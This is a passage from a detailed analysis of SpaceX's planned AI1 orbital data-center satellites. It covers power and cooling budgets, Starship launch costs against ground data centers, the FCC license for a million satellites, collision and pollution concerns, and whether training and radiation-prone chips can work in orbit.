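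The lower figure is realistic for the cheap cells SpaceX seems to be planning. The company plans to make its own ingots, wafers and cells in Bastrop, which suggests silicon rather than the more efficient but much more expensive materials common on satellites. Good silicon cells convert 22 to 24% of sunlight in tests at 25°C. They would lose roughly a tenth of that output at the temperatures they reach in orbit, and gaps between cells and wiring losses would reduce it further.

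A 150-kilowatt array leaves no power for the satellite's pumps, lasers and thrusters when the computers are at peak load. At the average load, 30 kilowatts remain for that equipment and for charging a battery, which can then cover the peaks.

At 250 watts per square meter, generating the newer figure of more than 250 kilowatts would require at least 1,000 square meters of panels. The wingspan has increased by only about 7%, so the panels would have to be more than 50% deeper from front to back. Alternatively, the satellite could use more efficient cells. At 25% efficiency, 735 square meters would be enough. If the array delivers 250 kilowatts, the satellite no longer needs batteries to reach peak power in full sunlight. SpaceX may have enlarged the panels after July, when Musk was still counting on batteries.

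Shadow is a smaller problem for AI1 than for most satellites. Although SpaceX promises "continuous solar power" on its website, the satellite would spend up to 20 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in darkness during a three-month shadow season. To run at 120 kilowatts through the longest shadow, it needs 40 kilowatt-hours of stored energy. The battery would discharge more than 1,300 times a year, and batteries last longer if they are never fully drained. If SpaceX used 60% of the capacity each time, it would need 67 kilowatt-hours, or about 330 kilograms of battery at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. That is around 15% of the mass implied by SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton.

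The panels also have to recharge the battery. The original array delivers an average of 119 kilowatts over an orbit with 20 minutes of shadow, just short of the average power the computers alone use. So SpaceX would have to slow the computers down for part of the year even with a battery large enough for the whole shadow.

SpaceX could also switch the chips off in the shadow. This would lose only about 4% of a year's computing time, because the shadow season is short and most passes last less than 20 minutes. A third of a ton of battery is hard to justify for so small a gain. But without it the chips would cool down and warm up more than a thousand times a year, which strains the joints between chip and package. A large HBM package has thousands of these joints. SpaceX has not said which option it will choose, and it could compromise by using a small battery to keep the chips warm and the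 memory powered.

The panels also produce less power as they age. Fast protons and electrons damage the crystal in the cells, and repeated heating and cooling can crack the connections between them. If the panels lose 2% of their output a year, they will have lost almost 10% after five years. To have 150 kilowatts left then, SpaceX would have to start with 166 kilowatts, or about 660 square meters. It has not said whether its figures are for new panels or panels at the end of their lives. In the October figures, 250 kilowatts of panels supply an average load of 160 to 210 kilowatts. That margin would comfortably cover aging and the satellite's other systems if the load were 160 kilowatts, but only just if it were 210.

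### Cooling systems already flown

The International Space Station has the largest cooling system in orbit. It sheds about 70 kilowatts through 422 square meters of radiator and cost up to $500 million, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. The station's radiators shed 166 watts per square meter. AI1 would have to shed about eight times that, and twice as much heat in total.

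Part of the difference comes from temperature. The station's ammonia leaves the radiators at about 3°C, because it cools cabins and equipment that must stay near room temperature. A surface at 67°C radiates 2.3 times as much as one at 3°C. The remaining factor of three and a half would have to come from keeping more outside heat off the panels and accepting a smaller safety margin. AI1's radiator is physically possible despite this difference, but nobody has operated one like it.

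Weight is the bigger problem. The station's radiators weigh roughly 14 kilograms per square meter. At that rate, AI1's radiator would weigh more than 1.5 tons, and the whole satellite is supposed to weigh about 2.1 tons. SpaceX needs a much lighter radiator that still holds ammonia at high pressure and survives hits from small debris. Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* mentions shielding against micrometeoroids and debris, which adds weight. A 183-square-meter radiator for the larger AI1 would make the weight target harder to meet, unless SpaceX also allows a heavier satellite.

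It is easy to make a radiator too small. The one on Starcloud's test satellite was too weak to let its single H100 run at full power, according to IEEE Spectrum editor Dina Genkina, quoted in Slashdot's *The Space-Based Data Center Hype Machine Is Already In Orbit*. A 700-watt H100 would need about 1.4 square meters of radiating surface to stay at 60°C, or 500 watts per square meter. AI1 would need to radiate 680 watts per square meter from each face, so it has to run warmer. Starcloud's satellite was only a small test, so its trouble is better evidence of a problem with that satellite than with radiative cooling.

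When SpaceNews asked about heat in March, Musk answered that it is "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space" and pointed to more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. AI1 also takes its solar arrays and thermal systems from the new Starlink V3, according to TechSpot. No other company has built so many satellites, and that experience is most useful for the solar panels, since Jin puts the V3's wingspan at about 60 meters, not far short of AI1's. It helps less with the radiator, because the Starlink satellites in service each use only a small fraction of 150 kilowatts, and some of that power leaves as radio signals instead of heat.

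SpaceX plans to launch two AI1 prototypes in early 2027. They could quickly show whether the radiator sheds 150 kilowatts at a temperature the chips can tolerate. It will take longer to find out whether the pumps and seals last. In July 2010, a pump failed on the space station and shut down one of its two main cooling loops, and astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. AI1 will have no astronauts to make repairs and will rely on redundant pumping loops. If they all fail, the chips will overheat within minutes at full power, and SpaceX will have to switch off the whole rack even if every processor in it still works.

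## Launch and cost compared with the ground

SpaceX has not published AI1's mass or how many of the satellites fit in a Starship, but its ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton implies a mass of about 2.1 tons each at the original peak of 150 kilowatts. At that power, a gigawatt would take about 6,700 satellites, and the ten gigawatts a year that Musk has linked to Dojo 3 would take about 67,000 a year.

The newer 250-kilowatt design would need only 4,000 satellites per gigawatt. If it also provides 70 kilowatts per ton, each would weigh 3.6 tons and the total mass per gigawatt would stay the same.

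### Flights per gigawatt

Starship can carry more than 100 tons to low orbit, according to Ars Technica's *Payloads used to dictate the terms of launch. That's finally changing* (2026). It would carry less to AI1's near-polar orbit, because Earth's rotation doesn't help a rocket launched in that direction. The folded satellites might also fill the cargo bay before they reach the weight limit. The table ignores cargo volume and shows how the number of flights changes with payload and satellite mass.

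| Payload and satellite mass | Satellites per flight | Flights for 1 GW | Flights per day for 10 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 tons, 2.1-ton satellites | 67 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 100 tons, 2.1-ton satellites | 46 | 145 | 4.0 |
| 75 tons, 2.1-ton satellites | 35 | 190 | 5.2 |
| 100 tons, 6-ton satellites | 16 | 417 | 11.4 |

The first row matches Patel's estimate of 100 launches per gigawatt, which Musk accepted. That estimate requires a payload well above 100 tons per launch. The last row uses Turyshev's assumption of 40 kilograms per kilowatt.

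With 46 satellites per flight, one launch a day would put up 2.5 gigawatts a year, a quarter of the rate Musk gave for Dojo 3. The two launches a week he expects in late 2027 would put up about 0.7 gigawatts a year.

Satellites also wear out. AI chips in data centers last roughly five years, so *SpaceX's orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* estimates that a fleet of a million satellites would retire about 200,000 a year. SpaceX would need 12 flights a day just to replace them. If it launched ten gigawatts of satellites a year, the fleet would stop growing at 50 gigawatts, because from then on every new satellite would replace an old one.

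### Starship in late 2026

Starship has made 15 test flights, and only the last two reached orbit. SpaceX hoped to recover both stages for the first time on the 15th flight, on 13 November 2026. The launch tower had caught the booster on three earlier flights, but this time SpaceX diverted it to the sea for safety reasons (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*). The booster fell into the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, according to AsiaOne's *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after double catch thwarted* (2026).

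The upper stage did better, releasing 26 Starlink satellites (EconoTimes, *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf*, 2026) and returning to Texas the next day, where the tower caught it. Jewett's *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time* (2026) called the catch a major milestone. SpaceX has now recovered both stages, but never from the same flight, and it has not yet reused an upper stage.

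If the 26 satellites were the new V3 model, which weighs roughly two tons, Starship carried about 50 tons, or half its advertised capacity. An AI1 weighs about the same as a V3, so a similar load of AI1 satellites would provide about four megawatts. Providing a gigawatt would take more than 250 such flights.

Musk told an investment conference in November that the first Starmind computers could launch in the third quarter of 2027, but called the date a guess, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). In August he had said the fourth quarter.

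### Launch cost per kilowatt

A satellite's launch cost per kilowatt is its mass per kilowatt multiplied by the launch price:

dollars per kilowatt = kilograms per kilowatt × dollars per kilogram

The first price in the table is what SpaceX charges for a Falcon 9, about $3,400 a kilogram. The second is a tenth of that, roughly what Starship would cost if SpaceX meets its goal for cutting launch costs. The third is the price at which Forethought thinks orbit could match the ground on cost.

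| Launch price per kilogram | AI1, at 14.3 kg per kW | Turyshev's satellite, at 40 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|
| $3,400 | $48,600 per kW | $136,000 per kW |
| $340 | $4,900 per kW | $13,600 per kW |
| $100 | $1,400 per kW | $4,000 per kW |

At Falcon 9 prices, launching an AI1 would cost more per kilowatt than a complete data center on the ground, at roughly $40,000. SpaceX pays less than its customers to launch its own satellites, but probably not enough less to make Falcon 9 practical for launching AI1s.

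Starship could reach $100 a kilogram if each of its two stages flew 20 times with little repair work between flights. This assumes that each stage costs $50 million to build, each flight costs another $5 million for fuel and operations, and the payload is 100 tons. Under the same assumptions, a launch would cost $1,050 a kilogram if SpaceX threw the rocket away after one flight, and no less than $550 if it reused the booster but lost the upper stage every time. The catch in November was necessary for reaching $100, but SpaceX still has to show how much work an upper stage needs before it can fly again.

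### Chips, electricity and buildings

Computers account for most of the cost of an AI data center. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At that rate, the Nvidia hardware for one 150-kilowatt satellite would cost about $5.3 million, roughly the same as on the ground.

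The website Mentat puts the cost of electricity for a rack on the ground at around $75,000 a year, which is what 120 kilowatts of continuous use costs at seven cents per kilowatt-hour. Over five years, that is $375,000, or about 7% of the cost of the chips. Even if the satellite were free, launching it would cost more than the electricity it saves unless the launch price fell below $175 a kilogram.

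Running the computers in orbit also saves the cost of a building, a grid connection and a cooling plant. If these cost $15,000 per kilowatt and last 15 years, the five-year share for a 150-kilowatt satellite is $750,000. Together with the electricity, the saving is $1.13 million per satellite over the five years. That has to cover the launch and everything on the satellite except the computers: the solar panels, radiator, pumps, lasers and thrusters.

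| Launch price per kilogram | Cost to launch one AI1 | Left to build the satellite, without computers |
|---|---|---|
| $3,400 | $7.3 million | nothing, with a shortfall of $6.2 million |
| $340 | $730,000 | $400,000 |
| $100 | $210,000 | $910,000 |

SpaceX has not said what an AI1 will cost to build. The company makes more satellites than anyone else, so $910,000 might be possible, but that amount would have to cover about 600 square meters of solar panels and a new kind of radiator. Building one for $400,000 looks very difficult. Tech Times noted in June that SpaceX had not yet answered whether computing in orbit would be cheaper than "a warehouse in Texas."

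The example favors orbit by assuming that all the chips work for the full five years. On the ground, a technician can replace a failed part and get the rest of the rack running again. If a satellite loses 9% of its remaining computing power every year, as Forethought assumes, it delivers an average of about 80% of its original capacity over five years. To make up the difference, SpaceX would have to launch 25% more satellites, adding $1.3 million of Nvidia hardware for each original satellite, or six times the cost of launching one at $100 a kilogram. Only part of this is an extra cost of being in orbit, because replacing failed chips on the ground costs money too.

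Turyshev found that replacing only the computers would save little. The satellites would also need to dock with a cargo ship or robot, and the coolant loop would need connectors that can be opened in orbit without leaking. SpaceX describes AI1's interchangeable compute section as a way to use chips from different suppliers, but doesn't mention swapping them in space.

Dojo 3 could improve these figures if Tesla makes the chip for much less than Nvidia charges, but it could also make data centers on the ground cheaper. Cheaper chips would widen the percentage difference in cost between orbit and the ground, because the satellite and launch would make up a larger share of the total. Orbital data centers would become more competitive only if the chip failed less often or let SpaceX build a lighter satellite.

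### Why the cost studies disagree

At a launch price of $100 a kilogram, Turyshev found computing in orbit more expensive than on the ground, while Forethought found it slightly cheaper, so the disagreement must come from something other than the launch price.

Differences in satellite mass can explain some of the gap between the two studies, which is at least 26 percentage points. At a launch price of $100 a kilogram, an extra ten kilograms per kilowatt adds $1,000 per kilowatt, or 2.5% of the cost of a data center at $40,000 per kilowatt. To account for the whole gap, Turyshev's satellites would have to be at least 100 kilograms per kilowatt heavier than Forethought's. Most of the gap probably comes from the cost of building the satellites, how long they last, and each study's assumptions about the alternative on the ground.

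Forethought compared three scenarios on Earth with three in orbit, each for a gigawatt of computing. It found that orbit can compete when launch costs about $100 a kilogram, assuming "modest reductions" in the mass of the servers and cooling system. Orbit might save money in its most optimistic scenario, where launch costs $50 a kilogram and the hardware is much lighter still. Lighter hardware, as well as cheaper launch, therefore makes orbit more competitive in these scenarios.

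Eric Berger of Ars Technica concluded in July that SpaceX's business case depends on exceptional performance from Starship, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026). That is true at today's prices, when launch costs as much as the data center. But once launch costs a few hundred dollars a kilogram, further cuts matter less than the price of the satellite and how long its chips keep working. SpaceX has a good record of making launch cheaper, but it has not yet shown how long AI chips can work in orbit, and even a very cheap Starship would not solve that problem.

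### The prospectus

SpaceX warned in the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale that computing in orbit might never become commercially viable. According to Mentat, an update for investors was much more confident and said that the physics needed "no magic."

Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX's managers doubt the plan. But investors who bought shares because of Musk's forecasts will find it hard to argue that the company hid the risk.

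The prospectus also names two large customers renting SpaceX's computing capacity, according to Tech Times. Anthropic reportedly pays about $1.25 billion a month and Google about $920 million a month. This capacity is on the ground, so while the contracts show that SpaceX can sell computing, they don't show that anyone will pay extra for computing in orbit.

### The license for a million satellites

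On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's application for up to a million satellites. The 15-year license is the first that the United States has granted for a network designed to process data in orbit. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) estimates that a million satellites would provide 120 gigawatts at AI1's original average load.

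GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) lists four deadlines SpaceX has to meet to keep the license. Satellites count only once they are working in their assigned orbits. The last column assumes 150 kilowatts per satellite.

| Deadline | Working satellites | Peak computing power |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | 150 kW |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 15 GW |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 75 GW |
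| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 150 GW |

The early deadlines are easy compared with Musk's own schedule, which would have SpaceX launching ten gigawatts a year by about the end of 2028. The last deadline is extremely hard, because SpaceX would have to add 250,000 satellites a year between 2038 and 2040. That would take about 15 flights a day at 46 satellites each, plus more flights to replace old satellites.

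Amazon, which is building a competing satellite network, and other objectors told the FCC that SpaceX was unlikely to launch every satellite and might need centuries to finish, Inquisitr reported. At two flights a week, launching a million satellites would take about 200 years. But if each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at about 24,000, so SpaceX would never finish at that rate. The objection depends on its assumption about Starship, but SpaceX has asked for more than it needed before. It sought permission for 42,000 Starlink satellites and has slightly more than 11,000 in orbit.

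The license's limit of a million satellites would not constrain Dojo 3. At 67,000 satellites a year, each lasting five years, the fleet would level off at about 330,000. Meeting Musk's target for Dojo 4 of more than 100 gigawatts a year would reach the limit in about 18 months unless the satellites became much more powerful.

SpaceX cannot yet use all the orbits it asked for. It proposed six altitude bands, and the FCC accepted its plan for avoiding debris in the two that lie entirely below 600 kilometers. The other four start at 686 kilometers or higher, and SpaceX must file a final debris plan before it launches anything there. The highest authorized orbit is 1,002 kilometers, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). A sun-synchronous satellite has to fly at about 1,400 kilometers to avoid Earth's shadow all year, so SpaceX's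 satellites will pass through the shadow for part of the year.

### Collisions

The main worry about a fleet this large is that satellites will hit each other or pieces of debris. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who tracks objects in orbit, told Scientific American that a hundred times as many satellites means 10,000 times as many close approaches "in the absence of careful station keeping." This is because close approaches depend on the number of pairs of satellites, which grows with the square of the fleet's size.

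SpaceX would coordinate its satellites' orbits. If satellites in the same band follow each other at fixed distances, they rarely come close to one another, and most of the remaining encounters are with debris and other companies' satellites. The number of those encounters grows only in proportion to the size of the fleet. Starlink satellites made more than 1,000 automatic avoidance maneuvers a day in 2025, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Privett quoted in *Reply To* on the British Astronomical Association's forum. A million satellites maneuvering as often as Starlink's did would make more than 100,000 maneuvers a day. The number could be higher because AI1 is a much bigger target than a Starlink satellite.

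SpaceX can automate the maneuvers, but the system must work almost perfectly. If one satellite in a thousand lost control each year, a fleet of a million would gain a thousand dead satellites a year that could not avoid collisions. Below 600 kilometers they would fall fairly soon, because AI1's huge panels create a lot of drag once the satellite starts to tumble. At 1,000 kilometers the air is much thinner, and dead satellites could stay up for a very long time, so the FCC has good reason to ask for more detail about the higher bands.

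The FCC normally requires satellites in these orbits to reenter the atmosphere within five years of the end of their mission. SpaceX wants to be able to move some of the higher ones into disposal orbits around Earth or into orbit around the Sun. The FCC put off a decision because the company had not provided enough information.

Sending a satellite away from Earth is much harder than letting it burn up in the atmosphere. Leaving Earth with ion engines takes a total change in speed of about seven kilometers a second, while dropping into the atmosphere from an altitude of 1,000 kilometers takes roughly a quarter of a kilometer a second. At the efficiency of Starlink's thrusters, propellant would have to make up about a quarter of the satellite's mass at the start of the trip. SpaceX would have to launch that propellant, which would raise the cost per kilowatt. The thrusters would also have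 to work reliably at the end of the satellite's life.

### Pollution and the night sky

Letting 200,000 AI1 satellites burn up each year would put about 430,000 tons of material into the upper atmosphere, 43 times the amount that changed temperatures there in the simulation van Berkel cited. The effect might not grow in proportion, and nobody has tested it at anything like this scale. Launching ten gigawatts a year for Dojo 3 would eventually add about a third of the 430,000 tons each year.

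Astronomers object that the satellites would spoil their observations. A sunlit satellite leaves a bright streak across a long-exposure image. According to GeekRadar, the American Astronomical Society worries that larger satellites in higher orbits could stay bright for longer than today's, and that heat from the computers could disturb infrared telescopes. The infrared interference is hard to avoid because AI1 can shed its heat only as infrared light. SpaceX could make the satellites darker in visible light, but a dark surface absorbs more sunlight and would need more cooling.

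*FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reported that the society was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's decision. The environmental law group Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental effects. SpaceX (2026) had argued in March that the law requiring federal environmental reviews did not apply, and that the FCC did not need to repeat work done by other agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA. It also said it was working with NASA to protect crewed spacecraft and science missions.

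Opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the approval, according to Pultarova (2026) in *Pollution and collision risks*. If the approval stands, SpaceX must report to the FCC twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often operators had to act to avoid a collision.

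## Whether a training chip can do its work in orbit

The November roadmap lists Dojo 3 as a training accelerator, but Musk has promised only "space-based AI compute," and most of what he and SpaceX have said about the satellites concerns inference. When Patel asked him in February whether the computers in orbit would mostly run inference, Musk answered, "Most AI will be inference." According to Basenor, in July Musk based AI1's power budget on chips that run inference around the clock and average about two thirds of their peak power.

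SpaceX's documents also emphasize inference. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives "inference demand" as an example of work for its satellites. In the glossary, computers on the ground are for "training and running AI models," while satellites are for data analysis, inference "or other machine learning." That last phrase could include training, but it doesn't commit SpaceX to training in orbit. SpaceX's Starmind page doesn't mention training.

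Musk also told Patel that already "inference for the purpose of training is most training." He presumably meant reinforcement learning, in which a language model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing. An xAI team leader said the company would run reinforcement learning and inference "at a large scale on the earth and probably soon in space," according to the newsletter of Physical AI Podcast & Summit.

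Satellites could do this part of training well, because the attempts don't depend on each other. A satellite running a model with a trillion parameters would produce at most a few megabytes of text a second, while one of today's Starlink lasers carries 12.5 gigabytes a second. At that speed, sending the satellite an updated model, at one byte per parameter, would take 80 seconds. A computer on the ground could collect the attempts and adjust the parameters. D3 would then contribute to training while running inference nearly all the time. It is much harder for the satellites to adjust the parameters together.

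### How much data satellites would have to exchange

Chips that train a model together must combine their corrections to it before starting the next round, so the slowest chip or link limits the speed of the whole group. If one satellite slows its chips to avoid overheating, every other satellite in the run has to wait.

The links between chips inside a single satellite are fast enough for training. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* compares AI1 to one Nvidia GB300 rack, in which the chips exchange terabytes a second over wires and share their memory. The Rubin rack that SpaceX now plans to fly works the same way. A training run too large for one satellite would have to send data between satellites by laser. Starlink's lasers carry about 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second, and SpaceX has not published a figure for AI1's.

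Suppose SpaceX wants to train a model with a trillion parameters on 100 satellites. At 16 bytes per parameter, a full copy takes 16 terabytes, which just fits into the roughly 20 terabytes of HBM in a Rubin rack. Each satellite can therefore hold its own copy and work on its own share of the text, and the satellites only have to send each other corrections by laser. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections is two terabytes. The satellites usually pass pieces of the set around a ring, each adding its own numbers, and then pass the totals around again. Each satellite sends almost twice the full set, or about four terabytes.

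The computing takes much less time. Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token. If a step covers 16 million tokens, each satellite processes 160,000 of them, which takes about 10¹⁸ operations. A Rubin rack running at 40% of its rated 8-bit speed would finish in 1.9 seconds.

| Link speed in each direction | Time to send 4 TB | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
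| 100 gigabits a second (Starlink today) | 320 seconds | 0.6% |
| 800 gigabits a second (Google's laboratory test) | 40 seconds | 5% |
| 10 terabits a second (Google's target) | 3.2 seconds | 37% |

The last column assumes that the satellites wait for each exchange to finish. Engineers usually overlap the exchange with the computing, but here that could save at most two seconds. Several lasers per satellite would help more, since four working in parallel could cut the exchange time to a quarter.

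A smaller model would not help, because the computing and the exchange both shrink in proportion. Adding satellites makes the problem worse, since each one has less to compute per step but still has to send four terabytes. Many large language models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model uses a tenth of them, the computing takes 0.2 seconds, but the satellites still have to exchange corrections for the whole model.

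### Training with fewer exchanges

The satellites could also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups and small language models, this worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

If DiLoCo worked equally well in the example, each satellite would compute for about 16 minutes and then exchange data for five, even at Starlink's present speed. It would spend three quarters of its time computing instead of less than 1%. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the results tend to get worse as the number of copies grows. Both 100 satellites and the 8,000 in van Berkel's calculation are far more than eight groups. DiLoCo makes a run on a few dozen satellites look plausible,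 though it would probably be much smaller than the largest runs on the ground.

A satellite training a model by itself would not need to exchange corrections. In three months, one Rubin rack at the speed assumed above could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. That should be plenty for many specialized models, perhaps including Tesla's driving networks. Tesla would first have to send up the training data. Its 1.5-petabyte set of driving clips from 2021 would take 33 hours to send at 100 gigabits a second, and its current sets are presumably larger. The upload would be inconvenient but feasible, although it is hard to see why Tesla would send the video to orbit when it has data centers in Texas.

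### Failures during a run

Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100 chips had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to Forethought. At the same rate per chip, a failure would interrupt a training run every seven hours on 100 satellites and every five minutes on 8,000. After each failure, the run restarts from the last saved copy of the model. In orbit, the operator would also need spare satellites close enough to take over.

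Patel raised this point with Musk, who said that chips are "quite reliable" once they have survived their first weeks of use, and that SpaceX could run them on the ground first to find the defective ones. This would help, because electronics often fail early. But a training run that synchronizes thousands of chips can stop when any one of them fails, so even reliable chips cause frequent interruptions. When a chip fails during inference, usually one satellite stops responding and others handle its requests.

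### Google's formation of 81 satellites

Google's plan for Project Suncatcher, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), estimated that tightly connected satellites need links of about ten terabits a second. Commercial laser links between satellites carry between one and 100 gigabits a second.

The main difficulty is distance. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the light that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance. After 5,000 kilometers, the beam is at least 95 meters in radius, and a ten-centimeter telescope collects about 1.6 millionths of a watt. The fast transceivers in data centers need more than a hundred times as much. The team therefore wants to fly the satellites close together and send 24 colors of light through each telescope, each carrying 400 gigabits a second, for a total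 of 9.6 terabits a second.

At very short range, one telescope's area could also hold several smaller ones, each with its own beam. A four-by-four array would work at 320 meters and multiply the capacity by 16. So far, the team has sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction across a short path in a laboratory, which is about 8% of the target.

In the paper's example, 81 satellites fly at an altitude of 650 kilometers in a cluster two kilometers across. Each follows a slightly different orbit, but all the orbits take the same time, so the satellites return to their starting positions after every lap and stay together without constantly firing their thrusters. During each lap, the cluster stretches and contracts twice, and the distance between neighbors varies from about 100 to 200 meters. Earth's bulge slowly distorts this pattern. Adjusting the cluster's shape slightly could reduce the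 drift to less than three meters a second per year for each kilometer from the center, which small thrusters can correct.

SpaceX could not simply copy this formation, because AI1 is at least 70 meters across, and two of them 100 meters apart would have at most 30 meters between their panel tips. But the satellites may not need to fly so close. Google calculates that a single beam with 24 colors works at up to about 300 kilometers, and 1,000 satellites spaced evenly around one orbit would be only 44 kilometers apart. Each would have only two close neighbors, which is enough to pass corrections around a ring but not to split a single layer of a network among many satellites. With such links, computing would take up more than a third of the time in the earlier example, even without DiLoCo.

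Other engineers would avoid lasers by joining the computers physically. In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), Bargatin, Jin and colleagues propose a long chain of computers and solar panels with 2 to 20 megawatts of computing power. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a single satellite whose computers exchange 800 gigabits a second over half a meter of copper. Both designs are meant for inference, even though wires would make training easier.

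Google's paper also considers a launch price of $200 a kilogram, which SpaceX and others have often cited as the point below which launch might no longer be the main limit on cost. At that price, launching a satellite like the Starlink V2 Mini would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life. American data centers pay between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt a year for electricity, so launch would cost about as much as the power it replaces. AI1 weighs less per kilowatt, so launching it would cost about $570. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and Google's team did not present it as a full cost study.

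The team calculated that the price of launch could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if the past trend continues. SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. At that rate, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tons to reach $200. That would take 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tons each, or twice as many with the current payload.

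### Two kinds of radiation damage

Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field stop most of the fast particles from the Sun and outside the solar system. A satellite lacks the atmosphere's protection, and one in a near-polar orbit also passes through regions where the magnetic field protects it less. Over the South Atlantic, it passes through protons that the field has trapped unusually close to Earth.

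The particles harm chips in two ways. Over months and years, they leave electric charge in the insulating layers around the transistors. The charge changes the voltage at which the transistors switch, and eventually some stop working properly. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads. A single particle can also do immediate harm by releasing a burst of charge as it passes through the silicon. In a memory cell, the burst can flip a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In a worse case, called latchup, it opens a path for a large current that can destroy the chip unless something cuts the power.

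Bit flips are more of a concern in modern chips because their transistors are smaller. Benjamin Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Engadget that a smaller transistor needs less charge to represent a 1, so a particle can flip the bit more easily.

When Patel asked how to design a chip like Dojo 3 for space, Musk said it should be "more radiation tolerant" and run hotter. This is better evidence that Dojo 3 will be toughened for space than reporters' inferences from the roadmap. But he also thought the design would be much the same as on Earth apart from running hotter, because a neural network with trillions of parameters can tolerate a few flipped bits.

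He is mostly right about inference, though it depends on which bit flips. Take a parameter with the value 0.01 in a common 16-bit format. If the last bit flips, the value changes by less than 1%. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, the value becomes about 3 × 10³⁶, which could ruin every answer that uses it. During inference the parameters don't change, so the satellite can compare them with a clean copy and reload any that are wrong. In training they change at every step, and a bad correction can spread to every satellite in the next exchange. Software can easily reject absurdly large numbers. Smaller errors are harder to notice, but training has many chances to correct them.

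### Google's test in a proton beam

Google's team tested its Trillium chip, a TPU (tensor processing unit, Google's type of AI accelerator), in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, while the chip ran AI workloads. The team expects a chip shielded by the equivalent of ten millimeters of aluminum to receive about 150 rads a year in orbit, or 750 over five years.

HBM was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose. It began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, while everything else still worked at 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested on a single chip. This is fairly good for D3, because at 150 rads a year, HBM like Trillium's would last about 13 years before the first irregularities, much longer than AI chips stay competitive. The margin is smaller in the higher orbits SpaceX has applied for. Near 1,000 kilometers, the dose can be several times as high, and at 400 rads a year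 the memory would reach 2,000 rads in five years.

For bit flips, the most sensitive parts were instead the processor's logic and its on-chip SRAM. Their errors were mostly silent, meaning the chip produced a wrong result without warning. These silent errors occurred about once per 17 rads. About once per 44 rads, HBM had an error that its correction circuits could detect but not repair. D3's change from SRAM to HBM therefore doesn't obviously make it more vulnerable to bit flips than the D1 would have been, and a detected error is easier to deal with than a silent one.

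At these rates, a chip in orbit would have about nine silent errors a year. The team calculated that a chip answering one request per second would make such an error about once in three million answers, and considered that rate probably acceptable. It said the effect on training "requires further study."

Error rates look worse for training because the errors from every chip add up. At Trillium's rates, the 7,200 chips in the 100-satellite example would produce a silent error every eight minutes and an uncorrectable memory error every 21 minutes. Each Rubin also has nine times as much HBM as a Trillium, so its memory might fail more often. In the test, an uncorrectable error stopped the program. A training run could be designed to continue by fetching the damaged data from another satellite, since each has a full copy of the model.

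This estimate could be too high. Even at its lowest setting, the beam delivered radiation about 7,000 times as fast as the chip would receive it in orbit. At that rate, a second bit in the same piece of data is more likely to flip before the memory can repair the first. Forethought expects only 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per chip a year, compared with more than three at Google's rate. However, the beam contained only protons. Heavier nuclei are much rarer in space, but they release more charge and are more likely to cause latchup.

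### Protection and its price

Shielding is the simplest protection. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so enclosing a whole rack would take about 250 kilograms, or 12% of AI1's mass. At $100 a kilogram, launching it would cost $25,000, compared with more than $5 million for the chips. But each additional layer helps less. A proton at the energy Google used can pass through 18 millimeters of aluminum, and many cosmic rays can pass through far more.

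Error correction adds spare bits to each piece of data. The usual code adds eight bits to every 64, or 12.5%, and can repair one flipped bit and detect two. According to Forethought, stronger codes that survive the failure of an entire memory chip can add tens of percent. Lee worries that constant correction will slow the computers down, so that they work in orbit but less efficiently than on the ground. But data center chips on Earth already use such codes, so only the additional repairs would put orbit at a disadvantage.

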